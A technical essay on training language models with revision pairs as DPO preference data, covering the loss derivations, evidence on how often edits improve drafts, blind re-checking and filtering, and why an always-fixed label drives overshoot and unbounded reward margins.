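# What models learn from revision pairs used as preference data

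## How a revision becomes a preference pair

Large language models learn much of their final behaviour from preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with one marked as better. Usually a person or another model has read both answers and picked one. For a revision pair, someone edits a draft, and the training set marks the edited version as better without anyone having to compare the two. This method is attractive because much of the editing happens anyway. Translators correct machine output before publication, and people who work with writing assistants and coding agents fix the output.

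Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, print a very small example from English–German translation. The source sentence is about a man who tried to justify his betrayal and whom the Patriots condemned as a coward and turncoat. The machine translation leaves the last word in English. The post-edit, which is the name for a machine translation that a human translator has corrected, changes that word to "Verräter" (traitor) and nothing else. A training record made from these texts has three fields, shortened here:

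| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Translate this text from English to German: "… the Patriots strongly condemned him as a coward and turncoat." |
| Chosen | "… die Patrioten verurteilten ihn entschieden als Feigling und Verräter." |
| Rejected | "… die Patrioten verurteilten ihn entschieden als Feigling und Turncoat." |

The prompt is the model's input, and a response is any text that answers it. The two responses in a pair are conventionally called "chosen" and "rejected", however the pair was labeled. A record made from a revision looks the same as one produced by a panel of judges. Pokharel and colleagues built 800 such records for training, 100 for each of eight language directions, from two post-editing collections that other researchers had assembled for other purposes.

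### From the record to the loss

The simplest way to learn from the record ignores the rejected side. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given text, here the revision alone, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word), $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. This is what usually happens to post-edits when anyone trains on them at all, according to Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. The raw translation goes in the bin, and with it the evidence of what the translator thought was wrong.

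Preference learning keeps both sides, and for that it needs a theory of how scores turn into choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

The left side is the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ on prompt $x$. The function $r$ gives each response a score, or reward, with $r_1$ short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2$ for $r(x,y_2)$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A response that scores 1 higher wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher wins about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons can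 therefore show whether a response is better or worse than others, but not whether it is good.

An older recipe fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gets rid of the separate model with some algebra. The aim is still high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, in practice usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note. The best possible model under that aim has a known form:

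$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

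$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages moving away from the reference. The score $\hat r(y)$ measures how much more probable the response $y$ has become than under the reference model, and the reward margin $m$ is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training starts with $\pi_\theta$ identical to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the margin is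 zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows, and pairs whose rejected response currently scores higher than the chosen one get the most weight.

For the translation above, this means raising the probability of the sentence with "Verräter" relative to the sentence with "Turncoat". Pokharel and colleagues found that the Llama model they started from scored the draft higher than the post-edit, with a gap of −3.72 (post-edit minus draft). DPO narrowed the gap to −0.26, so the model still scored the draft slightly higher.

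### Two ways to produce the data

The derivation of DPO treats each label as a draw from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If a response has a 73% chance of winning, about 27% of judgements should go against it. This fits the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, in which a model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller then chooses the one they prefer. The labeller could choose either answer. This is an independent comparison, meaning a judgement between two responses that were not written with reference to each other.

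Developers now often use a model in place of the human. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt and having a judge model score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest becomes the rejected one. The developers also drop any pair in which one text is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model doesn't learn that longer responses are better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a version with human judges, in which three to five annotators grade each pair on a scale that includes "slightly better" and "much better". The responses come from 17 models. Its developers keep the three annotations that agree most, and drop the pair if even those three differ widely.

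Revision runs the other way. Berger and colleagues draw the contrast as two small diagrams. In an independent comparison, arrows lead from both texts to the judgement. In post-editing, the machine translation and the judgement "the new text is better" both come first, and arrows lead from them to the new text, which the editor writes so as to make the judgement true. In symbols, with $\sim$ for "drawn from":

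$$\text{Independent comparison:}\quad y_1, y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \quad \text{label} \sim J(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

$$\text{Revision:}\quad y_l \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \quad y_w \sim q(\cdot \mid x, y_l)$$

The judge is $J$, and $q$ is the reviser, the person or model that edits the draft. The second line has no step that produces a label, and its chosen text depends on the rejected one, whereas neither response in the first line influences the other. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) stress this second difference in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. Only one response in a revision pair comes from the reference model, and they argue that this affects both the theory and the results in practice.

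Revision pairs also lack the information that annotator disagreement provides. When annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* disagree, it indicates that the two responses are close in quality, the instructions are unclear, or the choice is a matter of taste. No judge compares the two versions in a revision pair, so an edit that corrects a wrong answer and an edit that moves a comma enter the DPO loss with the same label. The size of the edit is still recorded, and Misra and colleagues use it as a cost in a separate learning method, but the standard DPO loss does not use it.

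### Where revision pairs come from

Translation already has a supply of human revisions. Berger and colleagues took theirs from public competitions in automatic post-editing, where each example contains a source sentence, a machine translation and a post-edit. They used 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian ones from Microsoft Office localization. Companies hold far more revisions. For *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) at Amazon drew on a large archive of translators' corrections to older systems and trained on about 24,000 English–Hindi and 10,000 English–Turkish examples. For Hindi, they kept only the edits that a classifier recognized as modernizing the style or tidying the punctuation.

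For writing assistants and coding agents, revisions come from user edits. When a user changes an email the assistant drafted and sends it, the deployment log records the context, the response and the edit. Misra and colleagues point out that one such entry supports several kinds of training at once. The edit can be a target for supervised fine-tuning or the chosen side of a preference pair, and training can also minimize the amount of editing. They argue that the data can be trusted because users edit to get a result they need, while annotators label pairs because they are paid to.

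Paid annotators produce revisions too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes a procedure that combines comparison and revision in a single record. Annotators see responses from two different models, pick one, and rate the strength of their preference on a four-step scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They then either rewrite the chosen response directly or give the model feedback and have it refine its own answer. For a portion of the prompts, this yields three ranked responses, edited > chosen > rejected, and Meta trained its reward model on these rankings along with the ordinary pairs. The chosen and rejected responses form an independent comparison, while the edited and chosen responses form a revision pair whose draft was already preferred to another response. The strength rating covers only the first of these pairs,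 since annotators give it before they edit. Meta kept only the pairs rated "better" or "significantly better" for training, so this filter doesn't test whether the edit was an improvement.

The remaining source is AI revision. The usual starting point is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. In that paper, a model responded to harmful requests, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, with a harmful draft. It then criticized the draft according to a written principle and rewrote it, and did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts. The revisions became targets for supervised fine-tuning rather than the chosen side of preference pairs. To make the preference pairs, the fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each prompt, and a separate feedback model judged which was less harmful.

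For those labels, Bai and colleagues used the probability that the feedback model assigned to each option, which worked much better than rounding to 0 or 1. In a variant where the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent gave the best results. The plain DPO loss, by contrast, gives each revision pair a hard label.

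Developers began turning revisions into preference pairs in early 2024. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a recipe for open models, uses the prompt plus the revision as the chosen side and the prompt plus the initial response as the rejected side. It credits the idea to the Anthropic paper, though Anthropic built its pairs differently. In the same month, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, presented this shortcut as a separate method, which skips ranking responses and uses drafts and revisions directly in DPO. Their task was to make a chatbot avoid a topic named in its instructions. A model wrote dialogues in which the chatbot wrongly mentions the topic, then rewrote the last turn without it. They produced 162,000 conversations and discarded those where the rewrite still mentioned the topic or the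 draft never had. This filtering checked the labels on the one property a program could test, whether the topic was mentioned. Other developers have a stronger model than the one in training write the revisions, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) did in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*.

### The assumption

All these recipes assume that every revision is better than its own draft for the purpose of the model's training. Formally, if $r^*$ measures how well a text serves that purpose, then $r^*(x, y_w) > r^*(x, y_l)$ for every record in the set.

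A preference pair only requires the revision to be better than the text it replaced, even if it still isn't good. Misra and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer pairs to plain imitation. A user may fix half of what is wrong and stop, so the edited text is a poor example to imitate, but labeling it as better than the original is still correct.

A revision is not always better than its draft. Berger and colleagues call post-edits reliable preferences "by construction" because the editor knows that the new text should be better. They are addressing a real problem, which is that translations can differ in fluency, faithfulness, formality and terminology all at once. They cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer and colleagues in which raters agreed less when choosing between two translations than when scoring on a five-point scale. But an editor who intends to improve a text can still introduce a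 mistake, swap one acceptable word for another, or change nothing. Pokharel and colleagues print a second German record, offered as a sample of their data, in which the chosen and rejected texts are identical, so no scoring function can rank one above the other. The direct test is to have a judge compare the draft and revision without knowing which is which, but none of the recipes above requires this.

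The last part of the premise, about purpose, can be false even when the editor did good work. In the study by Dhaipule and colleagues, translators improved the output of older systems. The model that Amazon now wants to train already translates better than those post-edits on most counts, but falls short of them on a few, such as following the company's style guide. The label correctly ranks the post-edit above the old draft, but DPO may still raise the probability of a sentence worse than the one the model would have written unaided. The gap between what the editors judged and what the model is meant to do can be wider still. Pokharel and colleagues trained models on translators' corrections, such as replacing "Turncoat" with "Verräter", and then tested them on two-turn dialogue, news summaries and instruction following, which the translators had not judged.

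## How often the revision is better than the draft

Comparing each draft with its own revision gives a win, a tie or a loss for every pair, but much of the published evidence is weaker than that. Researchers score all the drafts, score all the revisions, and report that the second average is higher. For pair $i$, write

$$\Delta_i = r^*(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r^*(x_i, y_{l,i})$$

for the amount by which the revision improves on the draft. A higher average only means that the $\Delta_i$ add up to more than zero, whereas the label on a pair is right only if that pair's own $\Delta_i$ is positive. Suppose 10 revisions out of 100 gain 10 points each and the other 90 lose 1 point each. The average rises by 0.1 points, and 90 of the 100 labels are wrong. Real data are unlikely to be this lopsided, but an average can't rule it out. What Berger and colleagues report for translators' post-edits is an average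 of this kind. The post-edits score higher than the raw translations overall, which leaves open how many individual ones were better.

### People revising text

In Afrin and Litman's *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement* (2019), crowdworkers judged 784 of 940 revised sentences (83.4%) better than the originals. Sixty students, all non-expert writers, had changed the sentences between drafts of their own argumentative essays, and the majority view of seven crowdworkers decided each case. They judged the other 156 sentences (16.6%) "not better", which includes sentences where the change made no real difference, so fewer than 16.6% got worse.

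The judges often disagreed. Their Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.20. Of the 748 changes on which at least five of the seven judges agreed, 88% were judged improvements. The judges also knew which sentence was the original. Afrin and Litman chose this deliberately, because a teacher giving feedback knows it too, but they acknowledge that it may bias the labels. A judge who expects revisions to be improvements will tend to favor them when unsure, so 83% is probably a little high. However, the judges saw each sentence without its paragraph, which may have lowered the figure, since a change such as adding "Also" at the start may only make sense in context.

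*Learning From Revisions* (Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth, 2021) reports a higher figure for Kialo, a debate site where users post short claims, other users propose edits, and moderators accept or reject them. Two of the three authors judged 315 edits. They thought 292 (93%) improved the claim, 8 made no difference and 6 made it worse, and they could not agree on the other 9. Agreement between them was good, with a kappa of 0.75.

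Several things could explain the gap of ten points. Kialo's moderators had already removed the edits they thought were bad. *To Revise or Not to Revise* (2023) notes that writers who revise their own text may lack the skill to improve it, and that this is less of a problem in revision histories that other people have reviewed. Many Kialo edits are also hard to get wrong, such as changing "insure" to "ensure" or adding a link to a source. But the judges were testing their own hypothesis that each version of a claim is better than the one before. They were also asked whether the revision had raised or lowered the quality, which told them which version came later, so this test was not blind either.

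For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA had one group of annotators write feedback on chatbot responses and paid a separate group to edit the responses to match. Early on, the editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues call these "bad edits" and had people redo them, which produced 3,274 responses with both a bad edit and a good one.

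In the samples the researchers inspected, the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors who disagreed with them. The researchers' explanation is that an editor who admits to a serious problem then has to fix it. The changes in length fit this explanation, since deleting text takes less effort than writing it. Bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good ones lengthened them by 33. Nobody compared the bad edits with their drafts, so the 3,274 cases don't show how often the edit was worse than the draft. They do show that a well-funded project can collect thousands of edits that its own developers reject.

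### Models revising their own answers

For AI revisers, *Constitutional AI* reports only averages. Bai and colleagues scored drafts and revisions with preference models, which are reward models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell, while a score combining the two went up. Labeling the revision as better is therefore right on average for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues warn that preference model scores become less trustworthy at high values.

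Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer questions with known answers, review their responses without outside help, and then answer again in light of the review. Accuracy fell from the first answer to the second for every model on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters.

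These accuracies limit how many of the revisions could have been wins. Let $a$ be the accuracy before the review and $a'$ the accuracy after it. Let $W$ be the share of questions on which a wrong answer became right, and $L$ the share on which a right answer became wrong. Then

$$a' = a + W - L, \qquad W \le 1 - a, \qquad L \ge a - a'.$$

Only a wrong answer can turn into a right one, which caps the wins. The drop in accuracy is the smallest share of right answers that the model can have spoiled. Applied to the first round of review, this gives the following, in percent of all questions:

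| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Most wins possible | Fewest losses possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 24.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 18.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 38.0 | 18.5 |

Judging by the final answer alone, if GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA answers had been made into revision pairs, at least 37.7% of the labels would have favored the worse answer, at most 24.2% would have been right, and the rest would have been ties. The GPT-4 and Llama 2 rows are based on 200 questions each, so GPT-4's 4-point drop on GSM8K is a difference of only eight questions.

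These models are from 2023, and their loss rates are weak evidence about current ones. But better drafts still leave fewer chances for a revision to improve on them, at least on questions where an answer is simply right or wrong. GPT-4 answered 95.5% of the maths problems correctly the first time, so at most 4.5% of its revisions could have been improvements.

Results from 2025 are more favorable to self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compares a range of methods and finds that they can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Models already trained to reason at length gained little, as would be expected if most of their first answers were already right. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning and found that every model tested sometimes noticed and repaired them, including models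 not advertised as able to do so. Success rates still fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points when the altered reasoning was the model's own (excluding the reasoning model R1). Planting errors also makes the task easier in one respect, because the revision cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Most preference data concern open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Wang and colleagues had one of NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter models criticize and edit its own responses. Its score rose from 57.6 to 64.6 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with easy prompts. On Arena Hard, where the prompts are difficult, it fell from 85.0 to 84.6, well within the margin of error. The edited responses were about 60% longer. With separate models trained to give feedback and make edits, the Arena Hard score rose slightly, to 87.0.

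The same researchers ran a small blind test in which three human annotators per prompt compared ordinary responses from the NVIDIA model with responses from the full feedback-and-editing system, in shuffled order. The system won on 16 of the 44 usable prompts, tied on 21 and lost on 7. It writes several drafts, edits them all and picks the best, so the test doesn't cleanly compare drafts with their own edits, and the selection probably accounts for some of the wins. Even with that advantage, the system lost about one time in six and tied nearly half the time.

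### Why revisions fail

A reviser can misjudge what is wrong with the draft. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, give an example from Yoruba. The source sentence is about four-month-old mice that no longer have diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as being about four rats that had developed the disease. A human rater gave this −11, on a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is the worst. In two revisions, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but didn't correct the mistakes about the animals' age and health. The human score after the second revision was still −11, but GPT-4's score for its own work had gone from −11 to 0.

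Xu and colleagues then repeated the exercise with outside feedback. A separate program with access to a correct translation gave GPT-4 the location and severity of the errors, but not how to fix them. After two revisions, the human score was −1. GPT-4 could evidently write a much better translation but had lacked an accurate account of the errors.

A larger test had the same result. A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations each from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, before revision and after ten rounds of it, and found no measurable improvement for any of the models. By an automatic measure, the text did become more fluent, so a judge who went by fluency would have preferred many of the revisions to the drafts.

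Other revisions fix one problem and create another. The loss of helpfulness in *Constitutional AI* is the clearest large-scale example, and Afrin and Litman give smaller ones. One student wrote that technology is changing the world, particularly the way we communicate, then cut everything but the part about communication. Most annotators judged the revision no better, since the shorter sentence lost some information. Another student introduced a grammatical error by changing "social networking provides us" to "social networkings provide us".

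Asking a model to revise can make its answers worse. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time through two rounds of review. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues think the underlying problem is that the models can't tell whether their reasoning is correct. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options all look somewhat relevant, so a prompt to reconsider easily leads the model to switch to one of them.

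Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent successes of revision come from a poor first prompt. In one task, a model has to write a text that includes a long list of given concepts. With prompts from an earlier paper, first drafts scored 53.0 and revisions scored 61.1. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the revision step into the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

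Finally, an edit may have nothing to do with quality. Skitalinskaya and colleagues removed Kialo pairs in which the meaning of the claim had changed, and found that most of these came from people reorganizing a debate. User edits must also include many changes unrelated to quality. For example, someone might change the restaurant in a drafted email because the group has changed its plans. The edit is necessary, but the prompt gave the model no reason to prefer the new version.

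Editors may be more likely to improve a draft when they have a stake in the result. Misra and colleagues argue that users edit to get a result they need, and translators have a professional interest in what they publish. The figures partly support this. NVIDIA's editors had no use for the responses they were editing, and they cut corners until someone checked their work. Kialo's volunteers, who presumably cared about the debates, edited well, though the moderators deserve some of the credit.

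But having a stake in the result doesn't make someone a skilled reviser. The student writers were revising their own essays and presumably wanted to improve them, yet about one change in six was no improvement. This counts against the claim by Berger and colleagues that post-edits are reliable "by construction". Professional translators are more skilled than students, and I expect few of their edits to make a text worse, but nobody in that study compared the drafts and revisions blind. A personal stake also makes the restaurant problem worse, because the more closely an edit fits what one user needs that day, the less it has to do with which text is better for anyone else.

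### Blind re-comparison and filtering

A blind comparison can test the assumption that the revision is better than the draft. A judge reads a random sample of pairs, with the two texts in random order and no indication of which is the draft, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge prefers the draft estimates the share of labels in the whole set that are backwards. The sample doesn't need to be large. If the judge prefers the draft in about 10% of 300 pairs, the sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points either way.

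Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from a maker of data-labelling software, describes checking an entire dataset that was labelled on a similar assumption, that the stronger model's response is better. The dataset, Orca DPO, has 12,859 pairs, and the chosen response is always the one from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither response is an edit of the other. Argilla shuffled each pair and had GPT-4 Turbo rate both responses. About 4,000 pairs were ties, and in about 2,000 the rejected response got the higher rating, so the ratings supported the original label in only a little over half the pairs.

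Argilla swapped the labels on the reversed pairs. It then dropped tied pairs, pairs whose better response scored below 8, and prompts that closely matched GSM8K questions. This left 5,922 pairs, and a model trained on them did better than the same model trained on all 12,859. Because the filtering also changed the data, the corrected labels may account for only part of the improvement.

The judge makes mistakes too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* puts GPT-4's accuracy as an annotator at 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better response. Leave out the ties, and let $p$ be the share of labels that are really backwards, $a$ the judge's accuracy, and $q$ the share that the judge reverses. If the judge is equally accurate whichever response is better, then

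$$q = pa + (1-p)(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - (1-a)}{2a - 1}.$$

For the Orca pairs, $q$ is about 0.23. With $a = 0.86$, the true share of backwards labels is about 12%, roughly half the raw count. With $a = 0.95$, it is about 20%. Both estimates are uncertain because accuracy on RewardBench may not carry over to these pairs. The judge may also be biased toward the original labels, because it belongs to the same family of models as the writers of the chosen responses. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 and two other models paraphrase translations from an outside system, and each model then overrated its own paraphrases. Hiding the order of the texts does not correct a judge's bias toward its own style.

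By the same arithmetic, replacing every label with a judge's verdict changes the share of wrong labels from $p$ to $1-a$, which helps only if the judge is wrong less often than the original labels are. Of the Kialo edits, 292 were better and 6 were worse. A judge with 86% accuracy would correct about 5 of the 6 bad labels but reverse about 41 good ones. Dropping the disputed pairs is safer than swapping them. It would remove about a seventh of the data and leave about 251 good labels and 1 bad one. For revision pairs from careful editors, a single model judge is therefore more useful for estimating the loss rate than for correcting individual labels.

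The model that writes a revision should not also judge whether it is better than the draft. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a model kept a revision only if it scored the new text higher than the old one, but the human rater still found no improvement after ten rounds. A small trained classifier is not much help either. The best one that Afrin and Litman built for student revisions had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for labeling every revision as better.

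An answer key works well where one exists. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise only the answers known to be wrong, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. They point out that this method isn't useful for answering questions, since anyone who has the key doesn't need the model. But it is a sensible way to build training data, because developers have the answers to their training questions and can keep only the pairs in which a wrong draft became a right revision.

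In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) have the model in training write its own response to every prompt before each pass through the data. They drop the pair if a reward model scores that response higher than the chosen one. They reason that a bad chosen response does more damage than a good rejected one, because making a bad response more likely takes probability away from all the good ones, while making one good response less likely still leaves the model many others.

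This filter suits cases like Amazon's, where the new model's output was already better than many of the old post-edits, but it doesn't check whether a revision is better than its draft. A revision that makes an excellent draft worse can still be better than what the model would write, and the pair then stays in the data with its label reversed. Morimura and colleagues also train their reward model on the preference data they are filtering. If those data are revision pairs, the reward model will have been trained on labels that treat every revision as an improvement.

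## What a label that never varies teaches

Even if a developer removes every pair whose revision is worse than its draft, the revision is still labeled as the preferred text in every remaining pair. The model can therefore learn only from the ways revisions, as a group, differ from drafts.

### A score for looking like a revision

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the Bradley–Terry model learns from data like this. They start from the distribution of the pairs and don't assume that texts have true scores. Their cleanest result applies when the chosen and rejected texts are drawn independently given the prompt. They warn that editing the rejected text to produce the chosen one breaks this assumption. The result is therefore a simplified picture of revision pairs.

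Let $p_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a revision for prompt $x$ is the text $y$, and $p_l(y \mid x)$ the same for a draft. Suppose a pair consists of texts A and B, and nobody has revealed which one is the revision. There are two ways the pair could have come about. Either A is the revision and B the draft, with probability $p_w(A)\,p_l(B)$, or the reverse, with probability $p_w(B)\,p_l(A)$. The chance that A is the revision is then

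$$\frac{p_w(A)\,p_l(B)}{p_w(A)\,p_l(B) + p_w(B)\,p_l(A)} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}.$$

This has exactly the Bradley–Terry form. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough scoring function, minimizing the usual loss recovers these probabilities. The score of a text is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among revisions to its frequency among drafts. They point out that the same ratio appears in noise contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. With revision pairs, the drafts take the place of the noise.

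The formula has no term for quality. If revisers mostly improve texts, good traits become more common and get a positive score. A reviser's verbal habits also become more common, so they get a positive score too, whether or not they make the text better.

A model trained on revision pairs doesn't learn to reward good qualities that revisers leave unchanged. Suppose 90% of drafts answer the question correctly and revisers change only the style, so 90% of revisions are correct too. Correctness then has no effect on the score. If judges instead compared independently written answers, they would usually prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, so their labels would teach the model to value correctness.

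### A trait that becomes twice as common

Suppose some trait appears in 20% of drafts and 40% of revisions. If the two sides are independent, the pairs divide up like this:

| | Draft has the trait | Draft lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Revision has the trait | 8% | 32% |
| Revision lacks it | 12% | 48% |

In the 8% and the 48%, the two texts are alike in this respect, so those pairs carry no information about the trait. Among the rest, the revision has the trait in 32 cases for every 12 in which the draft has it, a ratio of 8 to 3. The score difference between a text with the trait and one without it, other things being equal, is

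$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} = \ln\frac{8}{3} \approx 0.98.$$

DPO turns this score into behaviour. Putting the log ratio into the formula for the best possible model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the drafts come from the reference model, then $p_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\beta = 1$ the two cancel and the ideal model writes exactly as the revisers do, which is also what supervised fine-tuning on the revisions aims for. At smaller values of $\beta$ the ideal model goes further than the revisers did. The odds of the trait are 0.25 in the drafts, and the ideal model multiplies them by $(8/3)^{1/\beta}$:

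| $\beta$ | Share of the ideal model's texts with the trait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

The overshoot happens because the reward for the trait stays at 0.98 however common the trait becomes. Nothing in the objective sets 40% as the target, and a small $\beta$ only weakly penalizes going past it. This is harmless if the trait is correct spelling, but the revisers may have wanted advice to see a doctor in only 40% of answers. The model will add that advice nearly everywhere unless it also learns which prompts call for it.

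Independent comparisons can cause the same overshoot. Judges who chose the text with the trait 73% of the time would produce the same reward of 0.98. But their 73% would reflect a preference for the trait, whereas the revisers' 8-to-3 ratio only reflects how often they used it.

Real training stops well short of this optimum, partly because developers run a limited number of steps. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses training over a finite number of steps for this reason, whereas earlier theory assumed that training runs to convergence. Training also can't easily change one of a model's traits without disturbing others. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which training pushes a model than to how far the model moves.

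### Margins without a limit

A label that never varies also affects how strongly the model comes to favour the revision. Suppose that blind judges would prefer a certain revision to its draft 70% of the time. If their votes were the labels, the average loss at reward margin $m$ would be

$$-0.7 \log \sigma(m) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-m).$$

When 30% of votes dissent, the average loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, at a margin of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Beyond that point, a larger margin adds more loss on the dissenting votes than it removes on the other 70%.

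In a revision pair, the revision is always labeled as preferred, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimizes it.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response is certain to beat another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The ideal model then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty meant to keep the model near its reference has no effect on the outcome.

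They tested this on a toy problem with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put practically all the probability on the first response at every setting of the penalty. They also observe that DPO pushes the probability of a response with no wins in the data to zero, and in a set of revision pairs no draft has a win.

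Other preference data can have this problem too. If each judge has an 80% chance of favouring a response, there is a 51% chance that three judges all choose it, and many datasets have only one vote per pair. It usually helps that judges see many similar pairs and sometimes choose the other way, because a model that scores similar texts alike then has to compromise. With revision pairs, the only evidence against a trait is that it sometimes appears in the draft and not in the revision, as in the 12% of pairs above.

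Statisticians met this difficulty long before language models. In 1957 Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite Bradley–Terry estimates. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) states it in terms of sports teams. All the estimates are finite if and only if the teams cannot be divided into groups A and B so that A's teams won every game between the groups. The simplest failure is a player who wins every match. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) notes that the standard model gives that player an infinite score.

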